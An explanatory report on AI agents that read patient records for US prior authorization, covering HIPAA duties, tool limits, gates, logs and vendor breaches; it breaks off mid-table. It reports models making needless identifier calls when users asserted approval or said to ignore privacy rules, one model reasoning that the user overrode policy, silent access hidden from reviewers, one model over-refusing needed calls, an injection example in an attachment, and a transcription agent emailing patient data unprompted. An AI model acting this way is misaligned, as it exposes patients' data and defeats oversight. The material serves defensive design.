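# Safety of AI agents that handle patient records and route approvals in healthcare

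## What these agents do and which rules bind them

Healthcare organisations use AI agents for clerical work involving patient records. An agent here is a language model that chooses and carries out steps using software tools. It can open a chart, extract the passages relevant to a request, write a summary, and then decide the request or send it to a person. Hospitals use agents to prepare paperwork, and insurers use them to process it. Contractors often build and host the software for both.

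In the United States, much of this work concerns prior authorization, in which the payer decides whether to cover a service before the patient receives it. The agent reads protected health information (PHI), which is individually identifiable health information held by an organisation covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, or by another company on its behalf. Safety here means that the agent opens only the patient data its task needs, and that the decision it informs is based on what the record contains.

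### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot takes in text and returns text. If a nurse pastes a clinic note into one and asks for a summary, the nurse has chosen the note, and nothing happens to the patient's case until the nurse acts on the answer.

An agent works in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model its instructions, the case so far and a list of tools, such as tools for searching the chart, fetching a laboratory result, looking up a coverage policy or changing the status of a request. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is one request to one of those tools. The program runs the call, adds the result to the text the model reads, and runs the model again for the next step. The model's context is all the text it reads when it acts, including instructions, records, attachments, tool results and any memory stored from earlier work.

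The surrounding program, not the model, accesses the database, using whatever login its owners gave it. That login's permissions limit what the agent can open or change, regardless of its written instructions. The program can also check a tool call before running it, using a fixed rule or another model, and block it. This check is called a pre-execution gate. A drawback of the loop is that if the agent fetches the wrong patient's note early on, the note stays in the context for later steps.

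Insurers have long used decision trees to generate approvals, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF. A decision tree works on fixed fields, such as a diagnosis code, and always gives the same result for the same entries. An agent can work from free text, such as a physiotherapist's note that a patient stopped coming after three sessions. This makes an agent more useful than a decision tree but much harder to check.

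### Who uses them, and for what

Hospitals and clinics use AI to get paid and to get care approved. KFF describes tools that draft a visit note from the conversation, assign billing codes and write the supporting text for authorization requests. Patients also use AI services, some of which generate appeal letters from clinical guidelines, plan documents and the patient's medical information. For a single authorization request, one model can draft the visit note, another can write the request from that note, and the insurer's model can summarise both.

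The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate, published its *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* in May 2025. Of the 93 insurers that responded, 78 (84%) used AI or machine learning. Sixteen states ran the survey and required answers from insurers with more than $250 million in premiums or a significant share of a market.

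The 84% figure gets quoted a lot, and it is weak evidence about agents. NAIC's definition of machine learning takes in generalised linear models, a statistical method decades older than language models, and the figure covers everything from marketing to fraud detection. Answers were also due by January 2025, so they are nearly two years old. The questions on prior authorization are more telling. Among the 76 companies selling individual major medical plans, NAIC found:

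| Task in prior authorization | Using, planning or exploring AI | Already in production |
|---|---|---|
| Working out whether a service needs authorization | 26 | 7 |
| Reviewing requests for approval | 52 | 29 |
| Reviewing requests for denial | 9 | 4 |

According to the report's executive summary, 12% of companies use AI to deny authorizations. That figure counts the nine companies in the last row, five of which were still at the research stage. The numbers are also not entirely consistent. When NAIC asked about prior authorization as a whole, across all products, only 18 companies reported AI in production, though in another 41 answers companies expected it within three years.

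In the written answers, one company described scanning medical records to determine whether they meet clinical criteria. Another extracts information from scanned documents and shows it to a clinician, who must review and edit it. A third described a model built to approve requests or pass them to a person, but never to deny them. One insurer was exploring agents for claims processing, with a human in the loop.

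### How a prior authorization request moves

The details differ between plans, but the usual course is this:

1. A clinician orders a service, and the clinic's staff check whether the patient's plan wants to approve it first.
2. The clinic sends a request with codes for the diagnosis and the procedure, plus notes, imaging reports or other documents in support. Web portals, fax and telephone all remain in use.
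3. The insurer confirms that the patient is a member, matches the documents to the request and asks for anything missing.
4. A first reviewer, human or software, compares the documents with the plan's coverage criteria. If the request meets them, the insurer approves it.
5. If it does not, or if the documents leave the matter open, a clinician at the insurer judges medical necessity: whether the service is clinically warranted for this patient under the plan's criteria.
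6. The insurer sends its decision. A decision to deny, reduce or delay coverage on medical grounds is an adverse determination, and the patient can appeal it.

Agents can work at any of these steps. The fifth is the usual human approval point, where the workflow cannot continue until a named, qualified person decides. Medicare Advantage rules and a growing number of state laws require a health professional at this step before a medical denial.

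Appeals are a limited check on mistaken denials. Carroll (2025), in slides for state insurance legislators, cites KFF's figures for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that deliver Medicare benefits. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of prior authorization denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded. People presumably appeal the cases they expect to win, so that success rate may not hold for all denials. But nearly nine in ten denials were not appealed, and the appeals process would probably never catch an agent's error in one of those. Denials can have serious consequences. In a KFF survey that Carroll also cites, 26% of patients who had experienced a claim denial reported significant treatment delays, and 24% reported a decline in health.

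Time limits push insurers toward automation. In a 2024 rule, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, set new limits for several kinds of plan. These limits have been in force since January 2026 and cover medical items and services but not drugs. Employer plans follow older Department of Labor rules, and plans on the federal insurance marketplace have the same limits.

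| Kind of plan | Urgent request | Standard request | Must offer the new electronic interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 72 hours | 7 calendar days | Yes |
| Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program | 72 hours | 7 calendar days | Yes |
| Plans on the federal marketplace | 72 hours | 15 days | Yes |
| Private employer plans | 72 hours | 15 days | No |

These are maximums, though some plans can extend the standard limit in defined circumstances. The table does not cover traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorization for relatively few services and is testing AI-assisted review in a six-state pilot.

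From January 2027, the same CMS rule requires the plans marked in the last column to offer application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one organisation's software query another's directly. A clinic's system will be able to use the prior authorization API to find out whether a service needs approval and which documents the plan requires, send the request, and receive an approval, a denial with a specific reason, or a request for more information. Other APIs will pass patient data to treating providers, a patient's new insurer and apps that patients choose.

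All of them use FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a format that lets software request each medication, laboratory result or note as a separate item. Insurers' trade associations told state regulators in 2025 that companies could use FHIR for all their plans, not only Medicare and Medicaid, according to Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* (2025). The change would make it easier for an agent to request single items, but also to collect far more than a case needs. KFF warns that wider sharing could let companies capture data inappropriately and use it for other purposes, such as selling it or training new AI tools.

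### One request, and where harm can enter

In an invented example, a pain clinic asks an insurer to cover a spinal steroid injection for a patient whose back pain runs down one leg. The plan's coverage criterion requires the patient to have first tried six weeks of conservative treatment, such as physiotherapy and anti-inflammatory drugs. The insurer's agent makes tool calls to open the patient's records, summarises them, and compares the summary with the criterion. If the criterion is met, the agent approves the injection, but it has no power to deny a request. If the criterion is not met, or the agent cannot determine whether it is, it sends the request to a clinician with the summary attached.

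Harm can occur during data access, when the agent opens the records. The criterion requires several weeks of treatment notes and perhaps an imaging report. If the search tool returns the whole chart, the agent also receives the patient's psychiatric history and an old HIV test, neither of which is relevant to the injection. The agent's summary may not mention either one. Silent access occurs when an agent retrieves patient identifiers that never appear in its answer, so a person who reviews only the answer cannot detect it.

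Things can also go wrong at the decision. The summary might leave out physiotherapy the patient had at a different practice, count exercises a doctor recommended but the patient never did, or include a course of treatment that appears nowhere in the record. Someone may also have altered what the model reads in order to change what the agent does. This manipulated context can involve planted instructions, false facts, forged approvals or corrupted memory. If an attachment contains a line telling the reader to treat the six weeks as complete, and the model obeys it as if it were the insurer's order, the manipulation is a prompt injection.

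An agent that can't deny requests is safer, but it can still do harm. A wrong approval exposes the patient to a procedure that a few weeks of exercise might have made unnecessary. A wrong referral delays the decision by days and gives the clinician who makes it a misleading summary. Reviewers tend to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking (automation bias), so the agent's error can lead the clinician to deny the request.

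Automated processes went wrong in this way without any language model. KFF describes a case in which the Department of Labor alleged that a large claims administrator had denied claims in bulk without evaluating each one for medical necessity. The settlement set up a fund to compensate patients.

### HIPAA applied to an agent

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces HIPAA through its Office for Civil Rights. Three HIPAA regulations matter most for an agent: the Privacy Rule, which covers who may use and disclose PHI and for what purpose; the Security Rule, which covers the protection of electronic PHI; and the Breach Notification Rule. HHS wrote all three well before language models existed, and they apply to an agent much as they apply to any other software or employee that handles PHI.

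The HIPAA rules directly bind covered entities, which are health plans, healthcare clearinghouses (firms that convert billing data between formats) and providers that bill electronically. A business associate is a company that handles PHI on a covered entity's behalf, and it must sign a contract limiting how it uses that PHI. In the injection case, the clinic and the insurer are covered entities, and a vendor that hosts the agent for the insurer is a business associate. Insurers commonly use vendors for AI. Of the 78 insurers using AI in the NAIC survey, 43 built their systems in-house with third-party components, and another 12 had a third party develop them.

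Technology companies that act as business associates under HIPAA answer directly to HHS for the Security Rule and parts of the Privacy Rule, so KFF's statement that HIPAA does not apply to technology companies that access health information is too broad. The statement is true of many apps that patients choose themselves. Pennic (2026) reports in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* that HHS now defines a "personal health application" as a consumer-directed app that no covered entity or business associate manages. Once a patient sends a chart to such an app to draft an appeal, HIPAA generally stops protecting that copy.

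#### Minimum necessary, and why the insurer gets no exemption

Under the Privacy Rule's minimum necessary standard, covered entities and business associates must make reasonable efforts to use, disclose or request only the PHI needed for the purpose. They may not use or request an entire medical record unless they can specifically justify needing all of it.

The standard exempts disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment and requests by a provider for treatment. If the pain clinic asks the patient's family doctor for records to plan the injection, neither side has to trim them. The exemption is narrower than people often assume, because it doesn't cover a hospital's internal use of its own records. The hospital must still work out which staff roles need which categories of information, although it may conclude that treating clinicians need the full chart. An agent that summarises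 charts for those clinicians should fall under the same kind of policy.

When the insurer's agent reviews the injection request, the insurer is carrying out a payment activity rather than treatment, because HIPAA's definition of "payment" includes preauthorization of services. The minimum necessary standard therefore applies to the insurer, and also to the clinic when it sends the insurer documents. But the Privacy Rule lets one covered entity rely on another's request as the minimum necessary if the reliance is reasonable. So if the insurer's agent asks for too much, the clinic may well send it, and no one outside the insurer will have checked whether the request was too broad.

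#### Access control and audit logs

The Security Rule requires access controls that admit only "persons or software programs" with granted access rights, and an agent fits that wording well. The rule also requires a unique identifier for each user, so that the organisation can track who did what. Whether an agent counts as a user in its own right is debatable, but there is little reason to have it share a person's identifier. If an agent opens a patient's psychiatric history under a nurse's login, the log shows that the nurse opened it.

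Organisations must also have audit controls that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic PHI, and must regularly review the resulting records. The rule lets each organisation decide how detailed these records are. In the injection case, a log entry showing only that a service account queried the chart system at 10:42 would be of little use. A useful entry links each tool call to a patient, a request and the items returned. Without those details, nobody can detect silent access afterwards. The rule also requires an analysis of risks to electronic PHI, which an insurer should redo before giving an agent access to the chart system.

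#### When a mistake becomes a breach

The Breach Notification Rule defines a breach as an impermissible acquisition, access, use or disclosure of PHI that compromises its security or privacy, so access alone can be enough. The organisation must presume a breach unless a risk assessment shows a low probability that the PHI was compromised. The assessment must weigh the kind of information involved, who received or used it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

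HHS has said that violations of the minimum necessary standard can qualify as breaches and need the same assessment. An agent that routinely opens whole charts for injection requests could therefore leave the insurer with thousands of incidents to assess. Many might be low risk, particularly if the data never left the insurer's systems, but the insurer would need good logs to show that. The insurer must notify patients of a breach without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it, and must notify HHS on the same timetable if the breach affects 500 or more people.

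### What is changing, and what HHS has left open

HHS published a revised Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026. It takes effect on 19 January 2027, and organisations must comply by 19 July 2027. According to a law firm's summary, *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* (Hellman, 2026), covered entities will have 15 days instead of 30 to answer patients' requests for their own records. The rule also clarifies that "health care operations", another of HIPAA's categories of purpose, includes coordinating an individual patient's care, and it permits disclosures to social services agencies and community organisations for that work. Those disclosures remain subject to the minimum necessary standard.

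Care coordination and coverage review are separate purposes under HIPAA, even when the same insurer does both. An insurer that runs one agent for both will find it hard to show that data collected for care coordination was not used in its coverage decisions.

The Security Rule has not changed, but on 6 January 2025 HHS proposed a major overhaul that includes mandatory encryption and multi-factor authentication, with few exceptions. HHS also wrote that it expected organisations to include AI software that handles electronic PHI in their technology inventories. The proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments, and more than 100 health systems and other provider organisations joined a letter asking HHS to withdraw it, citing cost and unreasonable timelines, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. The EHR Association, the trade group for makers of electronic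 health records, objected in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that HHS would tie encryption and password requirements to "authoritative sources" without naming any.

McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that HHS has since moved the overhaul to its list of long-term actions and now projects a final decision in July 2027 instead of May 2026. Such dates are nonbinding planning estimates, and the existing rule still applies in the meantime, according to Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026). Anyone deploying an agent now should build to the current rule. Keeping the inventory would still be sensible, because an insurer needs a list of its agents to review what they open.

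Olsen (2026) reports in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that healthcare organisations wanted HHS to coordinate its AI strategy across agencies, support implementation and governance, and help evaluate tools. KFF found in May 2026 that few federal standards applied specifically to AI in coverage decisions. Federal employee benefits law requires employer plans to give members a "full and fair" review of every claim, but the government had not yet explained what that means when an AI tool does part of the review.

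## Limiting which patient data the agent opens, keeps and passes on

The minimum necessary standard obliges an insurer to limit the patient data its agent uses, but the insurer has to work out how. For an agent, that takes six steps:

1. List the fields each task needs.
2. Give the agent only the tools that return those fields.
3. Write the limits into the agent's instructions.
4. Put a pre-execution gate before each tool call.
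5. Log every call along with its purpose.
6. Audit the log against the list.

The first two steps provide most of the protection, because an agent cannot open data that none of its tools return. Written limits depend on the model following them, and an audit finds a mistake only after the agent has made it.

### Listing the fields and narrowing the tools

For the invented injection case, a field list for the insurer's agent might start like this:

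| Task | What the agent needs | What no tool should return |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm membership | Name, date of birth, member number, plan dates | Any clinical record |
| Match documents to the request | Request number, document type and date | The text of the documents |
| Check the six weeks of treatment | Recent physiotherapy notes, pain prescriptions, spinal imaging report | Psychiatric notes, HIV results, Social Security number |
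| Send the decision | Decision, reason, clinic's contact details | The chart |

The people who wrote the coverage criterion should probably write the list, since they know what evidence would satisfy it. But they can make it too short. The list above, for example, leaves out blood thinners, which raise the risk of bleeding from a spinal injection and would matter to a clinician judging medical necessity. Gaps like this are hard to foresee, so the agent needs a way to get more data. The simplest way is to send the case to a person who can open the chart.

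A general "search the chart" tool would let the agent get around the list. The insurer can replace it with a tool that fetches only physiotherapy notes written between two dates for the patient named in the request. The surrounding program should fill in the patient number itself so that the model can't pick the wrong patient. The agent's login should have the same limits, in case the tool has a bug.

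*KAIJU* (2026), a proposed control system for agents, applies this idea as "default deny". For each task, the system shows the model only the tools on an allowlist and rejects calls to any others. *From Single Chatbots to Governed Agent Ecosystems* (2026), a proposed hospital design, puts the restriction in the data layer. Every agent reads records through a view built for its role and purpose, and cannot bypass that layer. Such views would help an insurer that does both care coordination and coverage review, because each purpose would have its own view.

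Free text is the weak point in all of these designs. A physiotherapist may write that a patient missed sessions because of depression, and filtering by document type won't remove that sentence. The insurer can redact notes before the agent reads them, at the risk of removing information needed for the decision, or accept that some irrelevant detail will get through.

### How well written limits work

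The third step, which takes almost no effort, is to add a line to the agent's instructions, such as one telling it not to open identifying information unless the task strictly requires it. The best evidence on how much such lines help comes from *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026).

The researchers generated 100 synthetic patient records and replaced direct identifiers, such as names and Social Security numbers, with markers, which are made-up values in the right format that the researchers recorded. Each model had three tools. One returned the identifiers, and the other two returned clinical information and laboratory results with identifiers and dates removed. A marker could reach the model's answer only through the identifier tool.

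Five of the nine tasks, such as staging kidney disease or checking for drug interactions, needed no identifiers. The other four, such as looking up a medical record number, did. In each trial, the model decided which tools to call, then wrote its answer from the results, with no further calls allowed.

Lee and colleagues varied the restrictions in the model's instructions across four levels:

- an order to gather everything available with every tool, as a deliberate worst case
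- an ordinary assistant prompt with no limit on access
- a one-line instruction to open identifying data only when strictly necessary
- a full institutional policy, modelled on the minimum necessary standard, that named the identifier tool as restricted

They also framed the same request in seven ways. One was a plain request. In the other six, the user claimed to be a senior medical auditor, demanded output in FHIR format, declared an emergency, told the model to ignore privacy constraints, told it to pull the full chart first, or said every tool call was approved under a revised protocol.

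The five identifier-free tasks ran with every combination of framing, level and patient, for 14,000 trials. The other four tasks ran with five of the framings, for 8,000 more. Three models completed all 22,000 trials in five different wordings and two models completed them once, so the total is 17 × 22,000, or 374,000 trials.

#### The two rates

Both main measures use only the tasks that needed no identifiers. The tool invocation rate is the share of trials in which the model called the identifier tool anyway. The silent access rate is the share in which it called the tool but no marker appeared in the answer, so a reviewer reading only the answer would miss the call. If a model called the tool needlessly in 20 of 100 trials and markers appeared in 12 of those 20 answers, its tool invocation rate would be 20% and its silent access rate 8%.

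The results below are for the original wording. The first two columns leave out the worst-case level, since few organisations would order an agent to collect everything.

| Model | Tool invocation rate | Silent access rate | Silent access rate under the full policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
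| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Tighter limits reduced the tool invocation rate among the first three models from a range of 13.8% to 96.9% at the worst-case level to a range of 1.3% to 6.7% under the full policy. The remaining calls were harder to detect, because 48% to 93% of them left no marker in the answer.

#### Asserted approval

How the user framed the request had the largest effect. With a plain request at the three ordinary levels, those three models made needless calls in only 0.3% to 1.3% of trials. When the user merely said that someone had approved all tool calls, the rate was 43% to 76%.

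Under the full policy, the three models produced 332 cases of silent access in 10,500 trials. Of these, 251 followed the approval claim, 80 followed the instruction to ignore privacy constraints, one followed the instruction to pull the full chart, and none followed the plain request. In one trial that Lee and colleagues reproduce, Qwen3.6-Plus wrote in its reasoning that the policy restricted the tool, treated the user's instruction as overriding it, and made the call.

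An insurer should keep approvals out of the text the model reads, because the model cannot check whether a sentence claiming approval is true. In *KAIJU*, the person or system that starts a task sets a numeric limit on what the agent may do, and the model cannot change it. Each tool's author assigns an impact score of 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting, and a tool's score can vary with what each call asks it to do. If the limit is 0, nothing typed into the conversation will let the agent change a record.

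#### The two best models, and whether extra access helped

Claude Opus 4.8 made no needless calls at any level, even when instructed to gather everything. But it was too cautious under the one-line instruction, skipping 15.4% of the identifier calls that the other four tasks required. GPT-5.5 made needless calls in 20.9% of trials at the worst-case level, 0.51% with no limit, and none under either written limit.

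These two results are encouraging but have less evidence behind them than the rest. Lee and colleagues ran each model once, in one wording, and the models' reasoning settings differed. Both models also have successors, which an organisation would have to test for itself.

The study offers little evidence that the extra access improves a model's answers. Another model scored the answers for clinical quality on a four-point scale, and for the three models that made many needless calls, average scores were about the same with and without the identifiers. A small benefit remains possible, because a second scoring model agreed only moderately with the first. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.86 points higher with access under the approval claim, but in many of the trials without access it had failed to write a clinical answer.

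### Putting a gate before each call

A pre-execution gate catches some of what written limits miss. Lee and colleagues took 5,188 calls to the identifier tool that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the full policy, and put the same set through three gates. The tasks had needed 3,832 of the calls, and 1,356 were needless. Converted from percentages to counts, the results are:

| Gate | Needless calls let through, of 1,356 | Needed calls blocked, of 3,832 |
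|---|---|---|
| The same model checks its own call | about 12 | about 48 |
| A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, checks it | 0 | about 22 |
| Fixed rule based on the type of task | 0 | 0 |

Without a gate, silent access occurred in about 465 of 12,500 trials. With the self-checking gate, it occurred in two or three.

The model may have caught its own mistakes so well because the self-checking gate had only one decision to make and its instructions included the rule for making it: block the identifier tool if clinical and laboratory fields are enough for the task. All of the gate's 12 or so misses came when the user had told the model to ignore privacy constraints. The gate also read the user's request, so that instruction may have influenced it too.

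The fixed rule allows or blocks each call based on the task type, regardless of wording. Its perfect score was guaranteed because it used the same labels the researchers used to score the gates, but the reasoning behind it applies to real workflows. In prior authorization, the insurer's software usually tracks the current step, because the request arrives with a procedure code and moves through set stages. A table of tasks and permitted tools is then enough, and the insurer doesn't have to pay for a second model or have a second company handle PHI. An insurer needs a model as a gate only where the task has to be inferred from free text, such as a nurse's open question about a case.

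A fixed rule depends on tasks being labeled correctly. If the software labels a membership query as a treatment check, the rule will open clinical notes that the query doesn't need.

The self-checking gate also wrongly blocked 48 needed calls, or 1.25% of them. At that rate, an agent making 10,000 needed calls a day would stall about 125 times. Lee and colleagues recommend a logged override that requires someone to attest to the need, because staff who can't override a block may look for a way around it. The override should be a separate screen for a named person, because letting the agent accept it as a chat message would bring back the approval problem.

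#### How far the results carry over

The study used synthetic patients and tools that answered every request at once, without the permissions, errors and retries of a real chart system. The researchers labelled the tasks themselves, without a clinician's review, and gave the gates the criterion they had used for labelling. The gate results are therefore a best case for an organisation that has already written down what each task needs. They also come from one model's proposed calls, and the test of wrongly blocked calls covered only two of the seven framings. The researchers did not test instructions planted in a record or attachment, or whether an agent would try another route after a refusal.

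The study also counted only identifiers, not clinical facts, as needless, which limits its usefulness to insurers in particular. An insurer reviewing the injection request already knows who the patient is, but should leave alone clinical data such as the psychiatric history. The study didn't measure how often models open that kind of record without cause. The risk could be higher than for identifiers, because irrelevant clinical notes look more useful to a clinical task than a passport number does.

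The results also don't show whether the agents comply with HIPAA. Lee and colleagues point out that a test of each call is stricter than HIPAA's minimum necessary standard, though an organisation can still choose to hold its agents to that test.

### Logging the purpose and auditing the log

Chart systems already log who opened what. For an agent, each entry should also record the task and purpose of the call, and what the gate decided. For the injection request, an invented log might read:

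| Tool call | Purpose | Returned | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapy notes, March to August | Coverage review: treatment check | 4 notes | Allowed |
| Spinal imaging report | Coverage review: treatment check | 1 report | Allowed |
| Full chart | Coverage review: treatment check | Nothing | Blocked: not on list |
| Current medicines | Coverage review: treatment check | 1 list | Blocked, then released by a named nurse |

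The surrounding program should fill in the purpose from the workflow. If the model writes it, the log records the model's excuse.

An auditor can then compare the log with the field list. Any call that returned something outside the list without an override points to a fault in the gate or the tools. Frequent overrides for the same item suggest the list is too short, as with the medicines here. The auditor should also look for items the agent fetches in every case but never cites, which may not belong on the list. This takes some judgement, since an agent can properly read a report to rule something out and then leave the report out of the summary.

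### What the agent sends out

PHI also leaves through tool calls, which send text to other software. An agent that looks up a drug in an outside database has to send the drug's name, but it may also send the patient's name and diagnosis.

Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, measured how often GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B gave tools private information the tools did not need. They used 20 everyday requests, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office or emailing a manager to ask for a day off. With ordinary instructions, 81% to 88% of tool calls contained unneeded private information. With explicit privacy instructions and examples, 36% to 76% still did. In the email task, all three models told the manager about the user's anxiety and panic attacks. The models date from 2024, so current rates may well be lower. The sample was also small, and none of the tools was a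 hospital system.

The researchers propose software that rewrites a call before it is sent. A control that can only allow or block calls must either let the private detail through or prevent the task from being completed. The rewriting software can replace the full address of a cancer centre with "New York, NY" and still get the weather. The researchers tested it on 307 live calls using their own privacy risk score, which weighs how sensitive each item is against how far the recipient is trusted. The software cut the score by 81% to 92%, and every call remained usable.

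The software can remove only the identifiers it recognises. Its standard pattern matching found about 43% of direct identifiers, and an optional name-recognition component raised that to 74%, which is still too low to rely on for patient records.

A blunter control is to restrict where the agent can send anything. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. Each can connect only to destinations on its allowlist, and the network blocks and logs all other attempts, regardless of the agent's instructions. The agents hold no passwords, and a separate program adds credentials to each request in transit. An audit had found 12 access keys in one agent's startup file and another agent's stored credentials open to any program on the machine. An allowlist doesn't stop an agent from oversharing with an approved destination, so it works best alongside narrow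 calls.

### The copies that remain

When the agent reads a physiotherapy note, the note enters the model's context and perhaps the request logs of the company hosting the model. A developer's debugging record may also contain the whole exchange, and the agent may save a summary to memory. *From Single Chatbots to Governed Agent Ecosystems* suggests that hospital leaders should be able to answer "Where can PHI go?" with verifiable statements. For most agents, that means listing each copy, who can read it, and when it gets deleted.

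A log that stores everything the agent read is a second copy of that patient data, with weaker protection than the chart. The audit described above needs only references, such as a note's number and date. An investigator who needs the text can fetch it from the chart under the usual controls.

*Towards a HIPAA Compliant Agentic AI System in Healthcare* (Neupane, Mittal and Rahimi, 2025) describes a design that archives both the raw and the redacted version of every model response in a tamper-evident ledger, citing HIPAA's six-year retention rule. That rule covers written policies and the actions and assessments that the Security Rule requires organisations to document. It does not plainly require organisations to keep raw model output for six years. The raw text helps in an investigation, but keeping it for a shorter period in a separate, tightly restricted store would serve that purpose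 and expose less patient data.

An agent's memory can carry one patient's PHI into another patient's case. For example, the agent might save "completed six weeks of physiotherapy" while reviewing one patient, retrieve it while reviewing another, and approve an injection based on the wrong patient's history. An attacker can also corrupt the memory. Memory that holds patient facts should belong to one request, and the program should delete it when the case closes. If the agent needs lasting notes, such as how a certain clinic labels its faxes, a person should check that they contain no PHI.

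Agents that pass work to other agents create still more copies. Li and Xu note that the first agent typically hands over the entire conversation, even when the second needs only a small part of it. A hand-off should go through a field list like any other tool call.

### Exposures involving AI vendors and tools

Most documented exposures so far have had ordinary causes. The largest exposure close to prior authorization was at Xsolis, which sells hospitals and insurers AI-powered software for utilization management (reviewing whether care is warranted), according to The HIPAA Journal's *Xsolis Data Breach Affects 1.4M Individuals*. Attackers used phishing to get in in January 2026 and reached files Xsolis had received from its clients. Kovacs, in *Xsolis Data Breach Affects 1.4 Million Individuals*, reports that the files held Social Security numbers and treatment information, and that the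 breach affected 1,396,519 people. Many of them had probably never heard of Xsolis, and its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) begins by explaining that the patient's healthcare provider uses a vendor.

In 2024, the AI agent vendor Serviceaide left a database of patients at Catholic Health, a Buffalo health system, open to the public for nearly seven weeks. The database held information on 483,126 people, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Agentic AI data breach exposes 483,000 New York health system patients*. Serviceaide found no evidence that anyone had copied the data but could not rule it out.

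A smaller case shows the risk of keeping too much patient data. Lena Health, an AI care-coordination company, was slow to patch a known flaw, and a hacker took data on up to 3,651 patients from its cloud storage in December 2025. The stolen data included recordings of patients discussing their health by phone, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Starr Insurance Discloses Ransomware Attack*. If the company had deleted those recordings before the breach, the hacker could not have taken them.

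In all three cases, the vendors had gathered many patients' data in one place and failed to secure it; the model itself did not leak anything. This is a common problem in healthcare. Business associates were involved in 43% of healthcare breaches in the first half of 2026, according to *Vendors caused most of June's biggest health data breaches* (Rosanes, 2026).

Staff also send PHI to AI tools that their employer never approved. Diaz (2026) reports in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI* that Johns Hopkins alerted the patients after a worker did this. Healthcare Facilities Today's *Loma Linda University Health Experiences Data Breach via AI Tool* reports that someone mistakenly uploaded a patient file to an outside AI platform during a research study in May 2026, and the hospital had to ask for its deletion. Controls on an approved agent don't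 prevent such uploads, but giving staff an approved tool that does the job might help.

In one Canadian case, the software acted on its own. A physician had left an Ontario hospital in 2023, but his personal email address stayed on the invitation list for its liver rounds. In September 2024 he installed the transcription tool Otter.ai and gave it access to his calendar. Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* reports that the tool joined a meeting he did not attend, transcribed it, and emailed a summary with a link to the transcript to all 65 people on the list. The transcript covered seven patients. McCarthy Tétrault's *AI scribes and privacy risks* adds that the hospital discovered the breach only because of that email. The hospital could have prevented the breach by removing the physician's address when he left. An agent's access needs to end when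 the access of the person it works for ends.

None of these cases involves silent access, but this is weak evidence that it is rare, because an organisation that doesn't log each tool call cannot detect it.

### What the business associate contract must settle

A standard business associate contract may not fit an agent. Morgan Lewis' *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026), a law firm's guide, recommends mapping how data enters, moves through and leaves the system before negotiating. Drawing on that guide and on HIPAA's own requirements, the contract should answer these questions:

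- Which data may the agent open, and for which tasks? The field list can go in as an attachment.
- Which other companies receive PHI? The company hosting the model and the one storing the logs both count, and each needs its own contract with the vendor.
- How long does each company keep prompts, outputs, logs and memory? HIPAA requires the vendor to return or destroy PHI when the contract ends, where feasible, but an agent can accumulate years of copies before then.
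- May the vendor reuse the data or train models on it?
- Who can see the log of tool calls? If only the vendor can, the insurer cannot audit its own agent.
- Who must approve a new model, tool or subcontractor? Any of them can change where the data goes.

The law firm Morgan Lewis advises against using protected health information (PHI) to train general-purpose models, and against most other training on PHI unless the model runs in a closed environment built by or for the covered entity. But the firm warns that many vendors' contracts now include permission to de-identify data. Properly de-identified data is no longer PHI, so a vendor with that permission can generally train on it even if another clause forbids training on PHI. An insurer that wants to prevent this has to remove the permission to de-identify.

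Patients have filed a class action against Dayton Children's Hospital, alleging that it let Abridge, whose software records and transcribes visits, take recordings offsite and use them to improve its own products (Van Alstin, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). No court has ruled on the allegation.

### Proposed HIPAA architectures for agents

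Several research groups have proposed complete designs for agents that handle PHI. Most of the designs include access rules, redaction and an audit trail, but the groups measured very different things.

The 2025 design by Neupane and colleagues allows a request only if every condition in a policy holds. For example, a policy might let a cardiologist's agent read low-sensitivity cardiac records between 8:00 and 18:00. For an outside model, the policy also requires a business associate contract to be in force. Software then redacts PHI before the model reads the text and again after it responds.

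One feature tracks how much a session has revealed. It adds up the sensitivity ratings of the items opened, each from 1 to 5, and multiplies the sum by the number of accesses. In the paper's example, the limit is 10 for a billing clerk and 20 for a cardiologist. If each access opens one item of the lowest sensitivity, three accesses score 9 (3 × 3), four score 16 and five score 25, so the clerk would be cut off at the fourth item and the cardiologist at the fifth. Tracking the running total is sensible, but limits that low would stop almost any chart review.

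Redacting text before the model reads it also suits some tasks better than others. In one example, the software replaces a patient's lung cancer diagnosis with the word "Condition", which would make it impossible to judge medical necessity. Coverage review would need the software's option to remove only names and other demographic details.

Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) tested a later version on a much larger scale in *A HIPAA-Compliant Architecture for Agentic Clinical AI Systems*. The table compares both with the work already described.

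| Work | Tested on | What the authors measured |
|---|---|---|
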